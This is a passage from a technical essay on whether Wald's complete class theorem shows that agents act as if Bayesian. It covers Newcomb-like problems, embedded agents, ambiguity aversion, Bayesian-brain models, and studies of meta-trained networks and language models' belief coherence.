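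Newcomb's problem needn't cause this trouble. In a version that Aryal and colleagues tested, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average payoff in dollars is ten times that probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. This is linear in p with slope 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. The infra-Bayesian agent in the test chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, and an ordinary Bayesian agent that compared whole policies would have made the same choices.

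In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. If the predictor is never wrong, always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and always two-boxing pays $1,000. Choosing by a fair coin toss pays $500 on average, far below $500,500, the average of those two payoffs.

Randomising can also do better than the average payoff of the choices it mixes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) analyses a problem called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he survives if Death is waiting in the other city. Death knows the man's policy and independently picks a city with the same probabilities. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the man stays with probability p, his average payoff is 20p(1 − p). He gets 0 if he always makes the same choice,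 and an average of 5 if he flips a fair coin.

This can undermine Wald's theorem. Suppose an agent plays L or R, and a predictor guesses its move by drawing from the agent's probabilities. In one state the agent gets 10 if the move and the guess are both L. In the other it gets 10 if both are R. If it plays L with probability p, its expected payoffs in the two states are 10p² and 10(1 − p)². Flipping a fair coin gives 2.5 in each state, and it is undominated because changing p lowers one of the payoffs. But, as with the agent that forgot its first move, flipping the coin isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior, because under every prior either always playing L or always playing R averages at least 5.

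This agent can restore the averages by tossing its coin before the predictor looks and letting the predictor see the result. It then gets 5 on average in each state. The man in Damascus, by contrast, needs to keep Death from seeing how his coin lands, because otherwise he would certainly die.

Spencer and Wells use a similar case against causal decision theory. An envelope holds $40 and two boxes hold $100 between them. If a predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. They argue that the agent should take the envelope. But if the states are the boxes' contents, the two boxes average $50 in every state, so the envelope is never Bayes-optimal and a coin toss between the boxes dominates it. The toss is actually better than the envelope only if the predictor can't foresee how the coin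 lands, because otherwise the box the agent opens will be empty.

Bell and colleagues think that AI systems will often be in this position, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly and anyone with its source code may be able to work out its probabilities. In their main example, each self-driving car chooses at random every morning between careful and aggressive driving, and nobody else on the road knows which it chose. The results would probably favour careful driving. But if every car of that type were known to be careful, other drivers might cut in front of it, and journalists and researchers have already reported people bullying cautious cars. The experiment misses this effect because it measures how an act turns out while other people's expectations stay the same, and adopting a policy changes those expectations.

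In an abstract example from the same work, one action pays 1 and another pays 0, but both lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability that the agent takes the better action. An agent that follows dominance among acts always takes the better action and gets −24. The best policy takes it with probability 101/200 and averages about 0.5. Many learning programs estimate a value for each action and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a policy that takes only actions that are best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is two-boxing.

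### What the agent controls

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author, argues that Bayesian probability suits only the things an agent neither observes nor controls. He pictures the world as a network of influences in which the agent is one node. The agent observes the nodes that lead to it, so it doesn't need probabilities for them, and it controls the nodes that it leads to. The order in the network is logical, not temporal, so an accurate prediction of the agent's choice presumably counts as something the agent controls, even if the prediction came first.

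His reason is that if an agent's forecasts aren't Bayesian, some other forecasts would dominate them, that is, do better in every possible world. But this assumes that the facts don't depend on the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability x to the sentence "the forecaster gives this sentence a probability below 1/2" and is scored by squared error. If x is below 1/2, the sentence is true and the loss is (1 − x)², which is more than 1/4. Otherwise the sentence is false and the loss is x², which is at least 1/4. The best forecast is therefore 1/2. But a forecaster that says 1/2 can work out that the sentence is false. If it then lowered its forecast to 0, the sentence would become true and the loss would be 1.

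If "true" and "false" are the states, every forecast from 0 to 1 is undominated, so dominance rules none of them out. If the state is the rule that links the forecast to the truth, there is only one state, and 1/2 dominates every other forecast. But 1/2 is then just a good choice of action, and it doesn't measure how likely the forecaster should think the sentence is to be true.

One reader objected that most facts about the future, such as when the Sun will engulf the Earth, don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Garrabrant can agree, because in his network the agent doesn't control such facts. The same reader pointed out that Cox's theorem derives probability by extending logic to uncertain statements. That would give probability a different foundation, but it doesn't repair the argument from dominance.

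In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski suggested trying to formalise Garrabrant's argument. Another commenter preferred to drop probabilities and use only a utility function over *combined outcomes*, each of which specifies what happens in all possible worlds at once. Demski replied that this didn't affect the main issue, because one would still justify the utility function by rejecting dominated choices. He wasn't sure that Garrabrant's claim made sense, but thought the basic question was whether the complete class theorem can work in a logical setting that allows self-referential sentences. The other commenter had only a vague idea for an answer, which was to replace the usual logic with something else.

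Demski also suggested that bargaining might show why agents shouldn't accept every improvement. Suppose two agents get $10 if they agree how to split it, and nothing otherwise. If one offers the other $1, both do better if the other accepts. But an agent that knows the other accepts anything will offer $1, while an agent that knows the other refuses less than $5 may offer $5. As with Newcomb's problem, we can treat the offering agent's rule as the state, and refusing low offers is then an undominated policy. The example therefore counts against dominance among acts, but not against dominance among policies.

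### Agents inside their world

If we make the state a rule, we assume that we can separate the agent from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant compare someone playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change. For the player, the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and a clever enough player could keep every possible game in mind. An *embedded* agent has no such function, because it is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and its choice is itself a fact about the world.

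An agent that is part of the world can't list the world's complete states, because a complete description would include the agent in full detail. The agent would have to contain a model as big as itself, along with a model of everything else. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

A complete description of the world would include the agent's policy. But Wald's theorem requires a risk for every policy in every state, so each state must leave the policy unspecified and be compatible with every policy. Demski and Garrabrant note that separating the policy from the rest of the world in this way is most of the work in setting up a decision problem. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide, for instance, whether a copy of the agent, or a predictor's model of it, varies with the policy or stays fixed as part of the state.

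Suppose the state includes a predictor that is always right and tells the agent what the agent will do. If the agent's policy is to do the opposite, this is impossible, so the policy's risk in that state is undefined. If the policy is to do whatever the predictor announces, any announcement comes true, and the policy's risk depends on which announcement the predictor makes.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve part of this problem. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and give random answers where a definite one would lead to contradiction. Agents with access to one can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment, but they need unlimited computing power.

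An embedded agent can go wrong even in a very simple problem. Suppose it may take $5 or $10 and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5:

1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".
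2. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
3. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 holds because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logic can show this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that P has a proof.

An outside observer would write down payoffs of 5 and 10 and see that taking the $10 dominates. The agent chooses the dominated policy because it assigns the wrong payoff to the policy it doesn't follow.

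Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, often fixes this. But as with the self-driving cars, a single unpredictable act can have different results from a policy of acting that way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code, so it wouldn't be hired if its policy were to steal, though a single random theft might go unpunished.

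### Unknown consequences

Wald's theory takes each policy's risk in each state as given. But an agent may know exactly which state it is in without knowing what follows from that. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*.

Suppose an agent has one second to bet on whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is even. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The digits of π can't vary, so there is only one state, and the correct bet dominates the other. An agent that has no time to calculate and guesses wrong has followed a dominated policy. To be sure of avoiding dominated policies, it would have to know every relevant mathematical fact in advance.

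If we added an impossible state in which the digit has the other parity, neither bet would dominate. But we would have to decide which impossible states to include and what else is true in them. For example, it isn't clear what a correct calculation of π would produce in a world where that digit is different.

A prior over mathematical facts has a deeper problem, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Demski and Garrabrant explain that any prior a computer can use therefore leaves out every correct hypothesis. If the agent updates such a prior on each statement it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling.

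*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed in 2016, sets a lower standard. It requires an agent's beliefs to withstand only the Dutch books that someone could find with a limited amount of computation, rather than every possible one. Garrabrant says that agents of this kind don't seem entirely Bayesian to him, and suspects that this is because they can consider sentences about their own probabilities. A computer can meet this standard, but someone who has worked out more of the mathematics may still find bets that are certain to lose the agent money.

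## Does acting as if Bayesian mean having one prior?

If an agent meets every condition so far and its policy is undominated, then by the finite theorem, its policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. That prior doesn't necessarily describe what the agent believes, because many priors can account for the same policy equally well. The agent may also make other decisions that the prior doesn't fit.

### Beliefs and stakes

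In the coin problem, a wrong guess has a loss of 1 in either state, and matching the toss is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives bias 1/4 a probability from 1/4 to 3/4. If a wrong guess instead has a loss of 3 when the bias is 1/4, the same policies are undominated, but matching the toss is Bayes-optimal when that probability is from 1/10 to 1/2. So an agent that thinks the biases equally likely and minds both mistakes equally makes the same choices as one that gives bias 1/4 a probability of 1/4 and minds a mistake there three times as much.

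A Bayesian agent multiplies a policy's risk in each state by the probability of that state, and minimises the sum. If we multiply each state's losses by its own positive constant and divide its probability by the same constant, every product stays the same. We can then divide the new weights by their total so that they add up to 1, which doesn't change which policies are best. With suitable constants, we can turn any prior that is positive everywhere into any other such prior. The only feature of the prior that this rescaling always preserves is which states have zero probability.

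Watching the agent learn doesn't help identify its prior. After a head, Bayes' rule triples the odds on bias 3/4 whichever prior the agent started with, so the two agents above continue to make the same choices.

This isn't a problem for a statistician who knows how the losses in different states compare, but it matters for agents in general because preferences within each state fix a separate scale for each state. The statistician Herman Rubin accepted this in the axioms he published in 1987. According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour and made his axioms as weak as he could, but they still led to an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its utilities in the different states. Each weight is the product of a probability and a scale factor, and the axioms don't separate the two. Rubin compared the states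 to members of a group, whose utility scales nobody can compare in general.

He thought that an agent could be Bayesian without this separation. That is reasonable if we only want to know what the agent should do, since the weights determine that. But to know what it believes, we need the probabilities on their own.

Savage's theorem arrives at a unique probability by fixing the scales with a prize that is worth the same to the agent in every state. But the agent's choices don't reveal which prizes have this property. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 200. If an observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent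 at either rate, each rate must have a probability of 1/2. But the first ticket pays 100 yen and the second pays 200, so if the observer assumes instead that a yen is worth the same at either rate, the 100-yen rate must have a probability of 2/3. Both assumptions lead to the same predictions about what the agent will choose.

Philosophers and economists call this difficulty *state-dependent utility*. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that such representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. This seems right. An agent that thinks the rates are equally likely differs from one that thinks the odds are two to one. We might discover the difference by asking the agent or studying how it works, but we can't discover it from the choices that the theorem is about.

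### A prior for each problem

Rescaling at least leaves the agent with one set of weights. But even the weights can change from one problem to the next.

Suppose the safe lever in the earlier two-lever problem pays s, where s is between 0 and 1. The agent pulls twice, and the risky lever always pays 1 in state G and 0 in state B. The undominated unmixed policies are still to pull the safe lever twice, or to try the risky lever first and pull it again only if it pays. The two policies have equal expected totals when the probability of G is s/(2 − s), which is 1/3 for s = 0.5 and 2/3 for s = 0.8.

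Suppose the agent minimises its greatest regret across the two states.

| Safe lever pays | Policy | Total in G | Total in B | Regret in G | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Try risky, keep it only if it pays | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Always safe | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Try risky, keep it only if it pays | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

When the safe lever pays 0.5, the agent does best to try the risky lever with probability 2/3, which gives it an expected regret of 1/3 in both states. When the safe lever pays 0.8, it does best to try the risky lever with probability 1/3, for an expected regret of 4/15 in both states. Both mixtures are undominated. But a mixture of two policies is Bayes-optimal under a prior only if both policies are. The prior must therefore give G a probability of exactly 1/3 in the first case and exactly 2/3 in the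 second. No single prior makes both mixtures optimal, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the risky lever.

The prior that fits a regret-minimising agent comes from the structure of the problem. With s = 0.5 and a probability p of G, playing safe has an expected regret of p, and trying the risky lever has an expected regret of (1 − p)/2. A Bayesian would pick the option with the smaller expected regret, and that minimum is largest at p = 1/3. Statisticians call this prior *least favourable* because it is the one under which a Bayesian loses most from not knowing the state.

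*Regret Bound for Multi-Armed Bandits with Discounting* proves a general result of this kind for agents that pull several levers many times. Under its conditions, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee equals the expected regret of the best policy under the worst prior. In one example, the agent knows the biases of several coins but not which coin has which bias. The worst prior there treats every arrangement as equally likely, which looks like a sensible description of ignorance, but in the lever problem the worst prior depends on what the other lever pays.

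In a finite problem, an agent that minimises its worst-case loss follows a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the prior under which the lowest achievable average loss is highest. This prior can also vary with the problem.

An observer could still tell the regret-minimising agent from an agent with one prior by watching it across many problems. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) notes that a planner who maximises subjective expected welfare generically doesn't benefit from randomising, whereas a planner using another criterion may. In the lever problem, a fixed prior makes the two policies tie for at most one value of s, so an agent with that prior would have no reason to randomise at any other value. The regret-minimising agent randomises at every value of s between 0 and 1, so no single prior fits all its choices, though each choice fits some prior.

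### When the problems count as one

Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the safe lever pays 0.5 or 0.8, and the agent sees the amount before the first pull. If it treats each case as it did before, its expected total is 1.7 in G and 1.0 in B. But it could try the risky lever when the safe one pays 0.5 and always play safe when the safe one pays 0.8. That plan gives 1.8 in G and 1.05 in B, so it dominates the first.

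By the finite theorem, any undominated plan for the combined problem is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Under that prior, the plan's average payoff is half its average in the first problem plus half its average in the second. If either part of the plan weren't best under that prior, the agent could improve that part and raise the plan's average payoff. So both parts of an undominated plan must be Bayes-optimal for the same prior. The same argument applies to any finite number of problems, as long as each has a known, positive chance of arising.

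*Choosing how to choose* uses a version of Wald's theorem to reach a related result about agents that hold a set of probabilities instead of one. It evaluates an agent's way of choosing over a random draw of problems, under conditions that include ties being almost impossible. If a way of choosing doesn't almost always agree with some single probability, another way has a higher expected payoff in every state. An agent that refuses to settle on one probability therefore has a reason, by its own standards, to choose as though it had settled on one.

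The regret-minimising agent can avoid the dominated plan by minimising regret over the combined problem. It then tries the risky lever with probability 14/15 when the safe one pays 0.5, and never tries it when the safe one pays 0.8. Its maximum regret falls from 0.3 to 7/30. This plan fits a single prior, which gives G a probability of 1/3. But if the coin is biased so that the safe lever pays 0.5 with probability 2/5, the prior that fits the agent's best plan gives G a probability of 2/3. The prior changes when the probability of the 0.5 payoff drops below 4/9. So even the common prior depends on how often each problem comes up, although that frequency is no evidence about the risky lever.

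One of Rubin's axioms excludes this behaviour. Wechsler reports that Rubin called this axiom "nature isn't against you". It requires an agent that will face one of several problems, drawn at random, to choose in each as it would if that were the only one. The regret-minimising agent violates the axiom, because adding the second problem changes its probability of trying the risky lever in the first from 2/3 to 14/15. An agent that obeys the axiom and avoids dominated plans for random draws of problems must use the same weights in every problem.

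Whether an agent has any reason to obey the axiom depends partly on which problems it will face. If a coin chooses between the two levers, the agent really faces the combined problem, and treating its parts separately wastes money. An agent that plans its whole life as one policy is in this position, and if the other conditions hold, it acts on one prior over whole environments. But an agent that faces only the lever paying 0.5 gains nothing from being consistent with what it would have done if the lever had paid 0.8.

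Demski's own standard makes it hard to demand this consistency. He objects that Dutch books and money pumps rest on hypothetical games, and the same objection applies to a coin toss that never takes place. In *Complete Class*, he says his position is close to that of C. Manski's *Actualist Rationality*, except that Manski also rejects the complete class argument. Demski claims only that the theorem argues for "some" prior, and adds that realistic agents have further reasons to prefer priors that spread their weight widely. To conclude that an agent should have one prior for everything it might do, we would also need a reason to judge those decisions together.

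### People who avoid unknown chances

Many people would rather bet on known chances than on unknown ones. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and they call uncertainty without known chances *Knightian uncertainty*. Ambiguity aversion is a standard example of behaviour that no prior explains, but Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that the theorem also applies to people who dislike ambiguity. His *Waldian*, someone who uses Wald's approach to decisions, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, yet always chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. This holds even for someone who follows Wald's rule of minimising the worst-case risk.

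*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) explains the result with a variant of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black. A second holds 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. The agent can win a prize by betting on white from the first urn, white from the second or black from the second.

An ambiguity-averse agent may choose the first urn, with its 49 per cent chance of winning. No prior makes this the best choice, because under any prior one of the second urn's two colours has at least a 1/2 chance of winning. Yet neither bet on the second urn dominates the bet on the first. In 1961 Howard Raiffa replied that the agent could pick the colour by tossing a fair coin. This wins half the time whatever the second urn contains, so it dominates betting on the first. A Waldian who can toss the coin will therefore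 not choose the first urn.

The argument assumes that the agent rejects any option when another is better in every state, and that it values gambles with known chances by their expected utility. Greinecker and Kuzmics note that most standard models of ambiguity aversion meet both conditions, including the *maxmin* model, in which an agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility across several priors. The agent must also choose in advance and agree that the coin removes the uncertainty.

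This last point depends on timing. If the urn's contents are settled before the coin lands, the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever they are. If the coin lands first, the agent is left with a bet on one colour, and the urn might hold no balls of that colour. An agent that considers the worst case at that point values the bet at zero and prefers the 49 per cent. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, observe that the usual framework assumes the first of these orders. That assumption makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, but it excludes some plausible ambiguity-averse choices. The economist Saito treats the matter as one of the agent's own beliefs, and shows how its preferences over sets of options can reveal whether it believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty.

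Where Kuzmics's result does apply, it supplies a prior for each problem separately. If an agent can bet only on white from the first urn or black from the second, choosing the first urn is Bayes-optimal if it expects at most 49 black balls in the second. If it can instead bet only on white from either urn, choosing the first is Bayes-optimal if it expects at least 51 black balls in the second. An agent that chooses the first urn both times makes no dominated choice in either problem, but no single prior makes both choices optimal. If a fair coin decides which offer the agent gets, always choosing the second urn wins half the time whatever that urn contains, so it dominates always choosing the first. Raiffa's argument is the same, except that the agent tosses the coin.

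Financial economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a risk-neutral agent may buy or sell up to one unit. The agent considers every probability of the higher value from 1/4 to 3/4 possible, so the asset's expected value could be anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2. At any price inside that range, both buying and selling might lose money on average, so a maxmin agent does not trade. A risk-neutral agent with a single prior would be willing not to trade only when the price equals the asset's expected value under that prior.

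Greinecker and Kuzmics show that this difference disappears if traders use *limit orders*, which specify in advance what to do at each price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. One order buys below −1/2, sells above 1/2 and does nothing in between, just as the agent would if it saw the price first. Another buys below 0 and sells above 0. In addition to the first order's trades, the second buys with probability 1/4 at an average price of −1/4 and sells with probability 1/4 at an average price of 1/4. The asset's value cancels out across these extra trades, so the second order gains 1/8 more on average in both states and dominates the first.

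The cut-off at 0 is the median price in the middle range, so the order buys there as often as it sells. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in an earlier draft of *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, compare this to Raiffa's coin. The price randomises the choice as the coin would, but with a better result, because the agent buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. The 2022 version proves the general result without assuming that prices are uninformative. If prices vary continuously or the agent isn't risk-seeking, any limit order that doesn't fit a prior is dominated by a single order that needs no randomising. If the agent's preferences also agree with every ranking shared by all the priors in a set, the prior that fits its order can be a member of that set or a mixture of members, so it needn't be extreme.

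But the agent's behaviour, and so its apparent prior, still depends on whether the price was ever uncertain. Some ambiguity-averse agents would want to cancel their order once they saw the price, and would use the order to bind themselves, while others would stick to the plan. Greinecker and Kuzmics acknowledge that an agent that would stick to the plan acts like a Bayesian when it could have planned for every price, but may refuse to trade at the same price if it never had that chance.

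They also describe an agent that assumes the worst at each price separately and doesn't trade at any price from −1 to 1. Even this agent's behavior fits a prior on which the asset's expected value always equals its price. Some economists do believe this about efficient markets, but the agent may just be afraid of losing money.

### The Bayesian brain

Even statisticians who think everyone should have a prior disagree about what it means to have one. According to Wechsler, Rubin thought a person who follows his axioms has a true utility function without knowing what it is, and might need an infinitely fast and free computer to find it. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, thought a prior was a person's actual belief and that the person had to know it. Wald's theorem could at most establish a prior of Rubin's kind, which the person may not know.

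Some neuroscientists nevertheless use the theorem to interpret brains and neural networks as Bayesian. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, cite it to support the claim that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. They admit that the theorem doesn't specify the *generative model*, the assumptions attributed to the network about how its observations arise. So they choose a form for it in which each hidden condition takes the value 0 or 1. They show that, for a particular class of networks, the cost function matches the quantity that a Bayesian with such a model would approximately minimise.

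That match is informative because it relates specific parts of the network to specific beliefs. But it is derived from the algebra for this class of networks, and Wald's theorem contributes little. The cost function in Isomura and colleagues' paper depends on the network's observations and internal activity, whereas Wald's loss function depends on the state of the world and the action. Applying the theorem would require connecting the two. A network that is still minimizing its cost function may also be following a dominated policy.

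Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, defend *active inference*, a theory that takes the exchange between beliefs and stakes to its limit by replacing the cost function with prior beliefs. An agent that would usually be described as wanting to reach a place instead expects to reach it, and acts to make that expectation come true. Friston and colleagues object that ordinary theories of value are circular, because they define optimal behaviour as maximising value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. But the same objection applies to prior beliefs if we infer them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The paper tries to avoid this by deriving the priors from a general drive to reduce uncertainty, a derivation that needs a justification independent of Wald's theorem.

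Others have dropped the condition that the behaviour be undominated. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes the theorem to suggest that for any behaviour, including pathological behaviour, some prior belief makes it "Bayes Optimal". This is false if the loss and the list of states are fixed. In the coin problem, for example, no prior makes it optimal to oppose the toss. If we can freely choose the loss or add states, the claim is true but uninformative about the patient.

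A therapist may still find it useful to ask what someone would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense, although the explanation needn't be a belief. A person who always avoids lifts may think accidents are likely, or may know they are rare but dread them enormously. Taking the stairs makes sense in both cases, but reassuring statistics would help only in the first.

*Observing the Observer (I)* treats this problem more carefully, granting that infinitely many pairs of priors and loss functions could explain a subject's decisions, so inferring them has no unique answer in general. Its method therefore compares a few models and estimates the prior and loss within each. The experimenters also have to choose stimuli for which the models predict different behaviour. If two parameters affect the predictions in nearly the same way, the data can't separate them well. When the data can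 separate them, the estimates can be meaningful, but only relative to the models the experimenters chose.

How a subject decides and how well it does are separate questions. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that a Bayesian observer can perform suboptimally because neurons are noisy or exact calculation is too hard. It recommends testing models that combine a Bayesian or heuristic strategy with precise or imprecise computation. Wald's theorem concerns only the quality of the resulting policy, and an agent that uses Bayes' rule at every step can still end up with a dominated policy because it calculates badly.

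*The myth of the Bayesian brain* is harsher, and compares such theories to "mathematical fictions that never quite mapped to biological reality". That is a fair criticism of models that rest on the theorem alone, but too sweeping for models that make predictions and could fail. One way to make a prior testable is to estimate it in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. For example, an experimenter could estimate a subject's prior when the safe lever pays 0.5, then see whether the subject stops trying the risky lever when the safe one pays 0.8. The regret-minimising agent would fail this test because it would still try the risky lever a third of the time, even though it acts as if Bayesian in each task.

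## Do trained AI systems act as the theorem says?

A neural network can learn a Bayes-optimal policy without anyone applying Wald's theorem. Suppose developers train one on the two-lever problem, where the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the risky lever always gives 1 in state G and 0 in state B. They draw G in 40 per cent of the training episodes and adjust the network to raise its average total reward over two pulls. Always playing safe averages 1, while trying the risky lever and keeping it only if it gives 1 averages 1.1. If training finds the best policy, the network will try the risky lever. If the developers had drawn G in only 20 per cent of the episodes, trying the risky lever would have averaged 0.8, and the network would have learned to play safe.

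The average payoff over training episodes is an expected payoff, with the distribution of episodes as the prior, so a policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal by definition. This argument doesn't use dominance or mixing, and unlike Wald's theorem, it identifies the prior.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues made the argument in 2019 for *meta-learning*, in which a network with memory practises on many short tasks drawn at random and has to work out which task it is facing during each one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ten forecasting tasks and four two-lever problems with random payoffs. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, which lasted 20 steps and had a Bayes-optimal solution they could calculate. The networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and on the lever problems the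 networks earned almost as much as the optimal policy.

Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. When each lever either pays or doesn't, a Bayes-optimal agent has to remember only how often each lever has paid and failed. The researchers trained a further network to translate these counts into the first network's memory, and another to translate back. The translated memories produced nearly the same actions as the originals. This suggests that the networks store something like the information a Bayes-optimal agent would, although the memories alone often matched about as well before training as after it. The researchers suspect this is because even an untrained network with memory keeps some trace of what it has seen.

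Whether such an agent is Bayesian depends on its training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the objective and produced agents that were sensitive to risk or acted differently in situations they knew little about.

### From training to deployment

The general claim about agents is that capable systems, once deployed, will avoid dominated policies, as judged by their own aims. For this to be true, some process must also remove those policies.

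More training could make a system act as the theorem says, and so could competition, if developers drop the versions that waste money. But both processes select for the average payoff over the cases that come up, and people choose the payoffs. This pushes a system towards the Bayes-optimal policy for that mix of cases but barely affects what it does in rare ones. A flaw that lowers the payoff by 1 unit in one episode out of 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0001. If a state never comes up in training, the average doesn't constrain what the system does there.

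A system might also detect and correct its own waste. This would be closest to the general claim, but the system would need aims stable enough to measure waste by, and these needn't match its training loss. Suppose the risky lever was always on the right during training. A network could then reach the best average with the habit "pull the right-hand lever, and switch if it yields less than 1". If someone swaps the levers, the network will pull the safe lever, get 0.5 and switch to the risky one. This is the policy "safe, then risky", which is dominated in the problem with states G and B. The training succeeded, but the network learned a habit that happened to maximise the payoff when the risky lever was on the right.

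This question is harder to answer for language models, because developers train them on several losses in turn. They usually train a model to predict text first, then to produce answers that people rate highly, and then to succeed at tasks. The finished policy results from all of these losses and may not minimise any of them.

### Are language models Bayesian forecasters?

The text-prediction stage of training uses logarithmic loss. Under this loss, any forecaster is Bayes-optimal for the prior that puts all its weight on a source with the same probabilities as the forecaster. The claim that a language model forecasts as if it were Bayesian is therefore trivial unless we restrict which sources the prior may cover.

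*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) considers only sources for which the order of the data doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian with a prior over such sources must satisfy what the paper calls the *martingale property*. A Bayesian learns nothing from data it imagines, so its forecast must stay the same on average when it imagines more data. Suppose a forecaster starts with all biases of the coin equally likely and sees 15 heads in 50 tosses. It gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of heads. If it imagines that toss using its own forecast, it imagines a head with probability 16/52 and raises its forecast to 17/53, and otherwise it lowers it to 16/53. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is again 16/52, and it stays the same however many tosses the forecaster imagines.

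Falck and colleagues gave this test to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Given 50 real tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more, but they strayed from it more often when they generated 100. In a version with normally distributed numbers, run on every model but GPT-4, only GPT-3.5 avoided a clear failure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version written in ordinary words about patients' symptoms. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may have made them worse at this, as one would expect if a later loss partly overrides the earlier one.

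The failures rule out a sensible prior over coins with a fixed bias, but not a prior that also covers sources that change over time, and internet text contains many such sources. Falck and colleagues can reply that a good forecaster should drop such hypotheses when it knows that the order of the observations is irrelevant, as in a randomised medical trial. That is a fair criticism of the models as statistical tools, but it goes beyond the question of whether they fit some prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) continues this work by reading the probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

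### What current models believe

Newer models look much more coherent in simple decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model answers many different questions about the same unknown fact. The facts were whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model for one numerical probability, two ratings and 13 decisions.

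Some prompts described equivalent decisions in different words. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above 1/3, tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or describe acting as a bet that gained 2 points if the condition was present and lost 1 if it wasn't. A Bayesian given any of these prompts acts when its probability is above 1/3.

For the most capable of the nine models, a belief inferred from some answers correctly ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the remaining answers. The strongest model also had nearly the same probability threshold for acting under each wording of the prompt. Weaker models often had a higher threshold when the prompt described the action as a bet.

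This is good evidence that strong models can act on a consistent belief, but the prompts supplied the payoffs. That made it possible to separate beliefs from stakes, which an observer normally can't do from choices alone. For the same reason, the experiment tested whether models can adopt a given loss function, not whether they have one of their own. The decisions were also all one-offs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge.

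Two copies of one model can read the same evidence and act on different beliefs, because a model's belief can depend on the reasoning it produces. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in the reasoning explained about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but across conversations their probabilities often broke basic rules, such as that they must add up to 1. Without a reasoning step, models also failed to update accurately on evidence.

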